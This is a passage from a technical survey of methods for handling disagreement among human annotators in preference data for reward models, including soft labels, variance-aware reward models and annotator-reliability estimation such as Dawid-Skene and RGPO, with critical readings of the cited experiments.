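In practice, the reward model also has to fit thousands of other pairs, so the gap between two answers' scores never becomes infinite. Even soft labels lose some information, because a small gap can mean either that the two answers are about equally good or that people strongly prefer opposite answers.

Whether majority voting helps depends on why people disagreed. Suppose 75% of people prefer answer A, and developers label many such pairs by a majority vote of three people. The majority picks A 84% of the time, so the learned reward gap is about 1.7 instead of 1.1 with single labels. With five votes, it is about 2.2. If everybody prefers A and a quarter of the labels are mistakes, this increase partly corrects for the mistakes. But if a quarter of people really prefer B, it makes the reward model overconfident,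 and adding more votes makes the overconfidence worse.

### Leaving out the contested pairs

A developer who keeps only the pairs that annotators label unanimously gets few labelling mistakes, but also mostly easy pairs, because people agree most readily when one output is much better than the other.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this with OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. Some pairs had more than 20 votes. One pair, two similar summaries of a question about a road trip, split the votes 11 to 11. In another, all 22 annotators preferred the same summary. The researchers drew four training sets of 2,000 comparisons: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a set covering the range of agreement in the original data, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward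 model on each set.

The model trained on comparisons with a range of agreement levels predicted held-out choices best, and the one trained on comparisons with the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. The researchers also compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
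|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Gooding and Mansoor conclude that a range of agreement is better than high agreement alone, because models learn subtler qualities, such as coherence and relevance, from contested pairs. The table supports this for those two qualities. But the model trained on a range of agreement was much worse at recognising factual consistency, and its average was no higher than that of the model trained on high agreement.

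The random sample is the more informative comparison. The researchers acknowledge that its spread of agreement was nearly the same as that of the set they had chosen to cover the range, yet its correlation with factual consistency was 0.69, compared with 0.35 for the chosen set. Such a large difference suggests that much of the variation in the table depends on which 2,000 pairs a model happened to be trained on. The test on held-out choices also used randomly drawn pairs, which favoured the two mixed training sets.

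Gooding and Mansoor then used each reward model to fine-tune a small summarisation model. The reward model trained on comparisons with a range of agreement levels gave the best results, and the one trained on comparisons with low agreement gave the worst. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, so the result does not show which summaries people would have preferred.

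The best-supported finding is that the most contested pairs make a poor training set on their own. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this, since an 11–11 vote gives no indication of which summary is better. The experiment does not show what happens when a developer removes contested pairs from a larger collection, because that would also reduce the amount of data, and all four sets in the experiment were the same size.

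A filter also needs more votes per pair than most developers have. If people are evenly divided over a pair, four annotators will still all agree one time in eight. If everyone has the same preference but each annotator errs 25% of the time, at least one of the four will disagree with the others on about two-thirds of pairs.

### Keeping every vote

A soft label does not have to enter training as a fraction. If the vote was 3–1, a developer can list the pair four times, three times with A as the winner and once with B. The average loss over the four copies is

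$$-\tfrac34\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-\tfrac14\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

which is also the loss for a soft label of 0.75. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove the general version. Drawing one vote at random each time an item comes up has the same expected loss as training on the shares, but adds random variation to the updates. The more people disagree about an item, the more variation it adds.

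They tested the two approaches on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that many people had sorted into ten categories. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, for 200 passes over 8,000 of the photographs. With all the votes available, random votes and soft labels gave almost identical results. Both classifiers chose the most popular category about 87% of the time, and their calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from how often it is right, was about 1.9%. Training on majority labels lowered accuracy by about one percentage point but raised calibration error to 7%.

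When photographs had only 5 to 50 votes each, training on one vote at a time predicted the full range of human answers slightly better than training on soft labels did. It did better in all 12 comparisons, but none of the differences remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also found that predictions got steadily worse the longer they kept the same random vote before drawing another. Language models often train on preferences for only one or two passes, so using a single random vote per pair would discard the others. A developer should instead use the share of votes for each response or include every vote as a separate example.

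Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, found a similar pattern with small classifiers on three data sets. Soft labels raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3% on judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, for which each item had 100 votes. They made no significant difference to accuracy on ratings of politeness or on difficult photographs. On all three data sets, soft labels brought the predicted probabilities closer to the shares of annotators who chose each label. Singh and colleagues report that this gap shrank by 32% on average, but the reductions calculated from their results are 32% for photographs and 13% and 16% for the two text tasks, an average of about 20%.

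In both studies, soft labels reliably improved the model's probabilities but usually did little to improve its choice of the single best answer. We would expect this if the majority is usually right about which answer is more popular.

### Reward models on contested pairs

Preferences are harder to predict than the contents of a photograph. A reward model has to predict from the text of two new answers whether people will disagree about them. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can do this by training them from Llama-3-8B on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained each model either on the majority's choice or on every annotator's vote as a separate example. The table shows the average probability that each model assigned to the answer it scored higher on held-out pairs.

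| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, every vote | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, every vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one opposed the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Contested | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Using every vote made the reward models less confident about all kinds of pairs. They were still almost as confident about contested pairs as about agreed ones, although in theory the soft-label loss should lower their confidence more on contested pairs. The models were less confident when annotators had called a tie, so they had learned something about when two answers are equally good, but they had not learned to recognise answers that people disagree about.

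Divided opinion is difficult to represent with a single reward per answer. If annotators disagree about whether a long or a short answer is better, the model can represent this only by giving both nearly the same reward, and those rewards must also fit every other comparison that includes similar answers.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict two numbers for each answer, an average reward and a variance showing how much people's opinions of it differ. The model treats each annotator's reward for an answer as a draw from a normal distribution with that average and variance. It assumes that an annotator calls a tie if the two answers' rewards differ by less than 0.5, slightly prefers the answer with the higher reward if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and significantly prefers it if they differ by more. Training fits the predicted share of each verdict to the annotators' actual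 votes.

Suppose A's average reward is 0.5 higher than B's. The expected verdicts depend strongly on how much opinions of the difference vary.

| Standard deviation of the difference | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 48% | 48% | 2% | 0% |
| 2 | 31% | 19% | 19% | 15% | 16% |

In the first row, nearly all annotators agree that the answers are close. In the second, almost half of the annotators have a strong preference, some for one answer and some for the other. The average gap is the same in both rows, so a single reward per answer could not distinguish the two cases.

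This model predicted individual preferences about as accurately as the standard one (66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref, and 68.4% against 68.3% on HelpSteer2). It was better at identifying pairs with strong preferences on both sides. When Zhang and colleagues compared one such pair with a pair that annotators agreed on, the model ranked the contested pair as more divisive 61.5% of the time on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2. The standard reward models did slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier that predicted the whole distribution of scores from 1 to 5 reached 64.8% on HelpSteer2.

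These rates are too low for a developer to rely on for any single pair. But with three to five annotators, which pairs count as contested depends partly on chance, so even an ideal model would fall short of 100%.

### Fixing the scale of disagreement

Predicting a variance creates a problem when annotators say only which answer is better. If $r$ is an answer's average reward and $s$ is its standard deviation, then the normal model gives

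$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every $r$ and every $s$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. No number of comparisons can therefore show how far apart the rewards are or how much opinions vary, only the ratio of the two. The fixed cut-offs for ties and strong preferences in the previous model help with this, but many data sets record only a winner.

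Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, solve it by asking two more questions about each answer, whether it clears a low standard of quality $\tau_1$ and whether it clears a high one $\tau_2$. If an answer clears them with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, then

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$$

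Suppose the low standard is −1 and the high standard is 1. An answer that meets the low standard with probability 84% and the high standard with probability 16% has an average reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the probabilities are 69% and 31%, the average is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. More people find this second answer excellent and more find it poor.

Fang and colleagues compared this "anchored" model with a variance model without anchors and two Bradley-Terry models, one trained on majority labels and the other on soft labels. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for six of their experiments with human votes. It also gives the two Bradley-Terry models' Brier scores, the average squared error of their predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

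| Training data and model size | Majority | Soft | Variance, no anchors | Variance, anchored | Brier score, majority | Brier score, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1 billion | 58.6% | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 0.310 | 0.264 |
| MultiPref, 3 billion | 75.9% | 71.7% | 73.2% | 82.1% | 0.194 | 0.209 |
| MultiPref, 8 billion | 69.0% | 72.6% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 0.244 | 0.203 |
| HelpSteer2, 1 billion | 73.5% | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 0.198 | 0.204 |
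| HelpSteer3, 1 billion | 64.8% | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 0.252 | 0.222 |
| HelpSteer3, 3 billion | 77.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 82.7% | 0.178 | 0.169 |

Models trained on soft labels were more accurate than models trained on majority labels in three of the six experiments and less accurate in the other three. Their predicted probabilities were better in four of the six. On a second benchmark, they had better Brier scores in all six, though the difference was negligible for HelpSteer2. The variance model without anchors was more accurate than the soft-label model on MultiPref but less accurate on the other two collections, so adding a variance alone did not reliably improve accuracy.

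The anchored model was the most accurate in every row, but it had the answers to the two extra questions, which the other models lacked. In these experiments, those answers came from Skywork, an existing reward model with an accuracy of 93.1% on RewardBench, rather than from the annotators. Much of the gain may therefore come from copying a stronger reward model. To test this, researchers would have to give an ordinary Bradley-Terry model the same extra labels.

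Fang and colleagues also counted each tie as half a vote for each side and discarded any pair whose votes were exactly equal, so none of the four models trained on the most evenly contested pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these pairs are useful evidence that the two rewards should be close, so the comparison may understate the benefit of soft labels.

### Better probabilities and better answers

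Improving a reward model's probabilities does not always improve the outputs. Picking the best of several answers depends only on how the reward model ranks them, and soft labels often change that ranking little. Soft labels may matter more when training a policy, because an exaggerated reward gap pushes the policy further from its starting point.

Fang and colleagues tested reward models trained on MultiPref with a 1-billion-parameter policy, both for picking the best of up to 64 answers and for PPO training. A separate 13-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. The anchored variance model did best in both tests. Majority labels, soft labels and the unanchored variance model performed similarly in the best-answer test. In PPO training, the gold scores of policies trained with majority labels or the unanchored variance model soon began to fall, which is the pattern of overoptimisation.

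This result is the most direct evidence here that soft labels can produce a better policy than majority labels from the same votes. It is also consistent with the arithmetic, since majority voting enlarges the reward gaps on contested pairs. But it comes from one small policy and one gold model, and a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting policy might also have protected the policy trained on majority labels.

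If a developer already has several votes per pair, soft labels are a sensible default because they require no extra data. Majority labels are reasonable when the disagreement comes mostly from careless mistakes, or when the developer only needs to rank answers. Discarding contested pairs is harder to justify, unless a check shows that both answers are usually bad or the question has no clear meaning.

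Predicting variance is worth the added complexity only if the developer has a use for the prediction. Fang and colleagues found that they could pick better answers by lowering the reward of answers with uncertain scores. For example, a developer can rank answers by $r-1.28s$, the reward that 90% of opinions would exceed under the normal model. This favours answers that few people dislike over answers that some love and others hate, which may be suitable for safety advice but not for a poem.

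None of these experiments asked people to compare the finished policies, and using a language model as the judge instead of people would bring back the original problem. Zhang and colleagues found that such a judge named a winner for 74% of the contested pairs in MultiPref and 73% of those annotators agreed on. On requests with several possible meanings, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered more than one meaning and 6.9 to answers that asked the user to clarify. A developer might reasonably train a model to ask for clarification when people would read a request differently, but such a judge would score it lower for doing so.

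## Estimating how reliable each annotator is

Majority votes and soft labels count all annotators equally. If some annotators read every answer carefully and others often guess, a developer could get better labels from the same votes by giving the careful annotators more weight. Identifying the careful annotators is difficult. Some methods need the same annotator to label an item more than once, some need questions with known answers, and others need several people's labels on the same items.

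### Showing the same item twice

The simplest check is to have one annotator judge some items twice. A careful annotator should usually give the same answer both times, while one who guesses will do so only half the time. The Heidelberg translation researchers filtered their raters this way.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analyse this check with a simple model. An annotator judges a share $q$ of comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Half of the coin flips match the careful answer by luck, so the effect is the same as random label flips at a rate of $(1-q)/2$. Careful annotators can change their minds too, which the model allows for with probability $\delta/2$. The chance of the same answer twice is then

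$$P(\text{same answer})=\frac12+\frac{q(1-\delta)}{2}$$

If $\delta$ is 0.1, an annotator who is always careful repeats their answer 95% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the items repeats it 86% of the time.

The model does not account for annotators who are consistent without being careful. Someone who always clicks the left-hand answer gets a perfect score unless the developer swaps the answers the second time, and someone who always picks the longer answer gets a perfect score even if the answers are swapped.

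Many data sets contain no repeated items. In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024) look for inconsistency without them. They give a language model ten of an annotator's labels, have it predict the rest, and remove annotators whose labels it predicts badly. They tried this on two collections of online comments rated for offensiveness. One flagged annotator had called "Can't wait to see you guys" offensive and a crude sexual joke inoffensive.

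Removing about 30% of the annotators from one dataset and 45% from the other made it easier to predict what Democrats, Republicans and independents found offensive. This is partly a result of the method, because the researchers removed the people who were hard to predict and tested only on the remaining labels. An annotator may also be hard to predict because ten examples are too few to reveal an unusual but coherent view.

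### Checking against known answers

Developers can also mix in questions whose answers they already know. This works well for facts, but many comparisons of chatbot answers have no agreed winner, so companies often have an expert judge a sample of each annotator's work instead. The expert and the annotator may then disagree even if both are careful. Suppose careful annotators choose output A with probability $p$ and the expert chooses it with probability $p_e$. In the model by Liu and colleagues, the annotator agrees with the expert with probability

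$$\frac12+\frac{\bar c\,q}{2},\qquad \bar c=\text{the average of }4\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac12\right)$$

If both choose the more popular answer 75% of the time, $\bar c$ is only 0.25. The table applies the two formulas to an annotator who is always careful and one who guesses on a fifth of the items. The last column is a rough estimate of how many items a developer must check to tell them apart with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

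| Check | Agreement if always careful | Agreement if guessing on a fifth | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, $\bar c=0.25$ | 62.5% | 60% | 4,100 |
| Repeated items, $\delta=0.02$ | 99% | 89% | 50 |
| Repeated items, $\delta=0.2$ | 90% | 82% | 200 |
| Repeated items, $\delta=0.5$ | 75% | 70% | 860 |

A more sophisticated expert check could do better than counting agreements, but Liu and colleagues calculated a limit that no expert check can beat, even if the expert knows exactly what share of people prefer each answer. At that limit, a reasonably accurate check takes 100 to 500 items per annotator on three of four preference data sets. For someone who labels 1,000 items a week, that would mean checking a few hundred every week, and the developer might as well have the expert do the labelling. The fourth data set needs far fewer items because most of its comparisons have a clear winner.

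Liu and colleagues therefore recommend repeated items for preference data. Their case depends on careful annotators rarely changing their minds, and their main simulations of pay set $\delta$ to 0.02. The Heidelberg students were much less consistent. When they saw a comparison again, they gave the same answer about as often as the model predicts for careful annotators with a $\delta$ of 0.5. At that value, repeated items are still more informative than the expert in the table, but the developer needs hundreds of them per annotator.

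Neither check works when the annotators are ordinary chatbot users, who choose their own prompts and will not answer the same question twice on request. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) suggest showing such users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should pick the stronger model's answer more often than inattentive ones. If a fully attentive user picks it with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $q$ picks it with probability $\tfrac12+q(\mu-\tfrac12)$.

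If a user picks the stronger model 60% of the time, that rate alone can't show how attentive the user is. Attentive people may prefer that model 60% of the time and this user may be fully attentive, or they may always prefer it and this user may be guessing on 80% of comparisons. Cai and Li propose using a few tens of expert labels to separately measure $\mu$, the rate at which attentive people prefer the stronger model. But if $\mu$ is 60%, only ten percentage points above chance, 50 labels would give a standard error of about seven points. At that $\mu$, telling a fully attentive user from a pure guesser would take roughly 270 comparisons, even if $\mu$ were known exactly.

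### Pay that rewards care

Annotators' pay can also depend on how they do on a check. Liu and colleagues compare two simple schemes. One pays a bonus to annotators who reach a threshold, such as giving the same answer on 90 of 100 repeated items. The other raises pay steadily with the share of items that pass.

Under both schemes, pay depends partly on luck, since a careful annotator may have a bad week. Liu and colleagues assume that annotators dislike this risk and want compensation for it. They measure how much worse off the company is than if it could observe each annotator's care directly. With $n$ checked items, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ under the bonus and $1/n$ under the steady scheme. Checking four times as many items cuts the shortfall to a quarter under the steady scheme, but only to slightly less than half under the bonus. A bonus encourages extra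 care only if annotators might miss it, and the company has to compensate them for that risk.

No other scheme can improve on the $1/n$ rate. But if annotators can choose only from a few fixed levels of care, the bonus scheme's shortfall against the best of those levels shrinks exponentially, because the company only has to tell apart a few clearly different levels.

These are mathematical results with simulated examples, and Liu and colleagues did not pay any real annotators under either scheme. They also assume that people either judge carefully or choose at random. But under a contract that rewards consistency, a real annotator could earn full pay with little effort by always choosing the longer answer.

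### What agreement with other annotators reveals

If several people label the same items, a developer can score each annotator by how often they agree with the rest. Stiennon and colleagues collected the data for this by drawing 10% to 20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool. But the score depends on the other annotators, so a careful annotator in a group of guessers will agree with them little more than half the time.

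Agreement between two people cannot show which of them is more accurate, but agreement among three can. Suppose each comparison has a right answer, annotator $i$ finds it with probability $a_i$, and the annotators' mistakes are independent. If $A_{ij}$ is how often annotators $i$ and $j$ agree, then $2A_{ij}-1=(2a_i-1)(2a_j-1)$, and so

$$(2a_1-1)^2=\frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}$$

If the first annotator agrees with each of the other two on 58% of items, and the other two agree with each other on 52%, the right-hand side is $0.16\times0.16/0.04=0.64$. The developer can therefore calculate, without knowing any of the correct answers, that the first annotator's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 60% for each of the other two.

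The calculation needs a lot of data. Even with 2,500 shared items, the 0.04 in the denominator has a standard error of 0.02. The calculation also cannot distinguish accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% from accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40%, so the developer has to assume that annotators are usually right.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a more general method for estimating errors in patient records. It estimates a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix, for each annotator. Here is an invented table for an annotator who compares two chatbot answers.

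| True answer | Chooses A | Calls a tie | Chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Tie | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| B is better | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The table can show an annotator's habits as well as overall accuracy. An annotator who avoids taking sides has high numbers in the middle column, and one who favours whichever answer comes first has high numbers in the column for A.

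To fill in the tables, the developer would need to know the true answers, and to work out the true answers, the developer would need the tables. The method alternates between the two:

1. Start with a rough estimate of each item's true answer, such as the share of votes for each option.
2. Fill in each annotator's table as if those estimates were right. The entry for choosing B when A is better is the share of such items on which the annotator chose B. An item that is 70% likely to have A as its true answer counts as 0.7 of an item in the first row. Also estimate how common each true answer is.
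3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each true answer for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 is an application of Bayes' rule:

$$P(T_i=t\mid\text{votes})=\frac{\pi_t\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'}\pi_{t'}\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

$T_i$ is the true answer for item $i$, $\pi_t$ is how common answer $t$ is overall, and $y_{ij}$ is annotator $j$'s vote. $C^{(j)}_{t,y}$ is the entry in annotator $j$'s table for voting $y$ when the truth is $t$. The procedure is an example of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard way to fit models with unobserved quantities. After each round, the estimates fit the votes at least as well as before, but they can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones without being the best overall.

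Suppose two answers, A and B, are equally likely to be right before anyone votes. One annotator, who is 90% accurate, chooses A. Two others, who are each 60% accurate, choose B. If A is right, the probability of these votes is $0.9\times0.4\times0.4=0.144$. If B is right, it is $0.1\times0.6\times0.6=0.036$. The probability that A is right is $0.144/(0.144+0.036)=0.8$, although A lost the vote two to one. At least six annotators with 60% accuracy would have to choose B to outweigh the first annotator.

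This calculation assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. If the two who chose B did so because both like long answers, their votes are closer to one piece of evidence than two. This shared preference also inflates their estimated accuracy, because the model counts their frequent agreement as evidence that they are accurate.

### Crowd-BT, a version for comparisons

In the Dawid-Skene model, an annotator is as likely to get an obvious comparison wrong as a close one. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, instead combine annotator reliability with the Bradley-Terry model. In their method, Crowd-BT, the probability that annotator $k$ prefers item $i$ to item $j$ is

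$$P_k(i\text{ beats }j)=\eta_k\,\sigma(s_i-s_j)+(1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(s_j-s_i)$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the items' scores. An annotator with $\eta_k=1$ follows the Bradley-Terry model, one with $\eta_k=0.5$ guesses, and one with $\eta_k=0$ reverses every preference. This is the random-flip model with a separate flip rate, $1-\eta_k$, for each person. The method fits the scores and the reliabilities together.

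When there are few comparisons, an item that has won every time would get an infinite score. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) explains that Crowd-BT prevents this by adding an imaginary item that beats each real item once and loses to each once, according to a perfectly reliable annotator.

*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses nearly the same formula but assumes that unreliable annotators guess and never deliberately reverse their preferences. Suppose an annotator judges carefully 80% of the time and guesses otherwise. If they pick an item that the current scores favour 90% to 10%, the probability that they judged carefully is 88%. If they pick the other item, the probability is 44%, so that vote has about half as much influence on the scores. The fitting procedure is guaranteed never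 to worsen the fit from one round to the next, while the usual procedure for Crowd-BT has no such guarantee.

*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) still uses Crowd-BT as a baseline, but describes a version in which an annotator's reliability multiplies the gap between the two items' scores. In this version, an annotator with poor judgement gets close calls wrong but still recognises the better item when the gap is very large, whereas in the original formula a careless annotator makes mistakes however obvious the better item is.

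Crowd-BT suits a fixed set of items that people compare many times, such as documents or the models on a leaderboard. In chatbot training data, an answer often appears in only one comparison, so there is little data for estimating its score. A developer could instead use a reward model to produce the scores, and train it while estimating the annotators' reliabilities. The Dawid-Skene model is easier to apply here because it needs only several votes on each pair.

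### A test on chatbot training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses the Dawid-Skene model to prepare data for DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. Its procedure, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), estimates a table for each annotator and the most likely true answer for each pair. It drops pairs whose most likely answer is a tie and gives more weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

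An annotator's reliability score is the average of the diagonal of the table, which would be 0.6 in the invented example above. An annotator who ignores the answers would score 1/3. The 227 annotators in MultiPref had an average score of 0.65, and most scored between 0.5 and 0.8.

The researchers tested the trained models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. A language model compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a win rate of 36.9% before this training. DPO on MultiPref's ordinary majority labels raised it to 43.7%, and adding RGPO raised it to 46.6%.

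Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on 12 combinations of two base models, two data sets and three training methods. It improved the Arena-Hard win rate in ten of them. Both exceptions were on MultiPref with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, where DPO's win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1% and IPO's from 81.3% to 80.9%. On AlpacaEval 2, another automatic test, RGPO improved the win rate adjusted for answer length in all 12.

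So the procedure as a whole probably helps, but the gain may have little to do with knowing which annotators are reliable. One reason is that RGPO discards many more pairs than majority voting. On MultiPref, majority voting produces ties on 12% of pairs and RGPO on 29%, which leaves 9,177 pairs for training with majority voting and 7,424 with RGPO. RGPO can discard a pair that majority voting keeps even when all the annotators are equally reliable. Suppose four annotators all have the invented table above, and two choose A, one chooses B and one calls a tie. Majority voting picks A. If A, B and a tie are equally common as true answers, the Dawid-Skene model gives a tie a 49% probability and A a 45% probability, so RGPO drops the pair.

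Huang and colleagues compared RGPO with a simpler filter, which removed annotations that annotators had marked as unsure or as guesses. With this filter, DPO reached 45.2% on Arena-Hard, an improvement about half as large as RGPO's. But the filter removed only 4% of annotations, so the comparison does not show what would happen if a developer dropped as many contested pairs as RGPO does. Dropping the pairs with the closest votes until 7,424 remained would be a fairer comparison.

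The results on HelpSteer2 add to the doubt. That data set does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated every answer's first score as coming from one annotator, its second score as coming from another, and so on, for up to six annotators. RGPO still raised the Arena-Hard win rate on Llama from DPO's 35.0% to 36.7%. Huang and colleagues argue that the positions in the list of scores capture real differences, because scores in some positions follow different patterns. The first three positions resemble one another and the later ones differ, but this could simply be because not every answer has more than three scores, so the later positions cover a different selection of answers. If RGPO works almost as well with these made-up annotators, filtering and weighting may account for much of its benefit. Shuffling the annotators' identities in MultiPref and running RGPO again would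 test this.

The reliability scores are also unstable for annotators who labelled few examples. MultiPref has about 184 annotations per annotator on average, but they are unevenly spread. Huang and colleagues found that most annotators with scores below 0.4 had very few labels, so a low score can reflect too little data.

The weighting is mild. A pair has a weight of 0.50 if four equally reliable annotators split two to two, compared with 0.88 if they are unanimous. The researchers tried six values of $\lambda$, which controls how much the weights differ, and Arena-Hard win rates ranged from 44.3% to 46.6% with no clear trend. All six beat ordinary DPO, but the headline gain of 2.9 points comes from the highest result. The average of the six is 45.3%, which would be a gain of 1.6 points. Each result also comes from a single training run.

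### Leaving out the weakest annotators

A simpler policy is to drop annotators who often disagree with the rest. Stiennon and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's summary comparisons, and it did not help the reward model. They also found that labels annotators had given with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but that keeping them was still better than dropping them.

The earlier formula for close pairs helps explain why. Suppose most annotators have an error rate of $e$, and the developer is deciding whether to add a small number of labels from a worse group, counting every label equally. The new labels contribute some signal and some noise, and the balance is positive as long as the worse group's error rate is below

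$$\frac14+\frac e2$$

If most annotators are wrong 16% of the time, as the 73% agreement in OpenAI's project suggests, a weaker group is worth keeping unless it is wrong more than 33% of the time. If labels are weighted by each annotator's accuracy, even annotators only slightly better than chance are worth keeping.

OpenAI's weakest annotators were probably well within this limit, because the company had already screened applicants and fired the worst performers. On the hardest comparisons, the weakest annotators agreed with the researchers about 65% of the time, roughly as often as the researchers agreed with one another. In an unscreened crowd, where some people may click at random, removing the worst annotators could help much more.

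Stiennon and colleagues also usually had only one label per comparison, so dropping a worker meant losing most of that worker's comparisons. RGPO uses four votes per pair in MultiPref and keeps every annotator. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, but the older one shows that a low agreement score alone doesn't justify discarding someone's work.

### Consistent minorities

The main objection to estimating reliability from other people's labels is that it treats the consensus as the truth. For example, annotators from two countries at war with each other may give opposite answers about who is winning. Dutta and colleagues point out that if most annotators come from one country, a method that removes outliers will remove the other country's view.

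The Dawid-Skene model can make this worse than majority voting does. Suppose all annotators misclick on 5% of comparisons, and a minority prefers the opposite answer to the majority on 20%. The minority's labels match the majority's view 77% of the time, so if the model treats that view as the truth, it estimates their accuracy at 77% and everyone else's at 95%. If two people from each group label a pair on which the groups disagree, and each chooses their own group's preferred answer, a vote would be tied, but the model assigns a 97% probability to the majority's answer. The minority annotators get less weight only because their taste differs, since they misclick no more often than the others.

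Huang and colleagues describe their estimate of the true preference as a way of combining different views that is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer". But RGPO still gives DPO one winner per pair and reduces the influence of people who often prefer the losing answer.

Checking annotators against their own earlier answers avoids this problem, since an annotator with minority views can still be consistent. The two approaches can flag quite different people. Dutta and colleagues compared the annotators flagged by their consistency check with those flagged by CrowdTruth, which scores people by agreement with others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.35 to 0.40 in one collection and 0.16 to 0.20 in the other. Two randomly chosen halves of the annotators would overlap by 0.33.

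A consistency check can still change the balance of opinion, as removing the least consistent annotators did in the PluriHarms data.

### A separate truth for each group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) estimates each annotator's reliability without assuming that every item has a single true label. Its model gives each item a separate true label for each group of annotators, such as an age group. It then estimates how often each annotator reports their own group's true label rather than answering carelessly. Someone who disagrees with the majority but agrees with their own group therefore keeps a high reliability score.

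The researchers tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 annotators, of whom 20% belonged to a minority. Each annotator labelled about 17 items, and the groups disagreed on a share of items that varied between runs. NUTMEG's reliability estimates had an average correlation of 0.81 with the annotators' true reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an earlier model that assumes one truth per item. NUTMEG was also much better than MACE at recovering the minority's opinions and almost as good at recovering the majority's. However, the simulation favours NUTMEG because it generated labels the way NUTMEG assumes people do.

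Recovering a minority's opinion takes many more labels per item when the minority is small. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its opinion with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, more than 15 were necessary. Both cases involve at least 1.5 minority labels per item on average, so recruiting more annotators from the minority would be cheaper than collecting more labels from everyone.

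Results with real annotators were mixed. Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers on ratings of politeness and offensiveness, grouping annotators by gender, age, race or education. For politeness, the classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's spread of opinion better than those trained on majority labels, MACE's labels or all the raw labels. For offensiveness, the classifiers did not differ significantly. The researchers read the examples and found that annotators mostly disagreed about cases such as friendly remarks with vulgar words, and that these disagreements did not align with the demographic groups.

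NUTMEG treats disagreement within a group the way older models treat all disagreement, so a person whose taste differs from that of their own group still looks careless. In chatbot comparisons, the most common source of disagreement is how much detail people want, which may have little to do with age or education. Ivey and colleagues suggest grouping annotators by how they label instead, but they did not test this.

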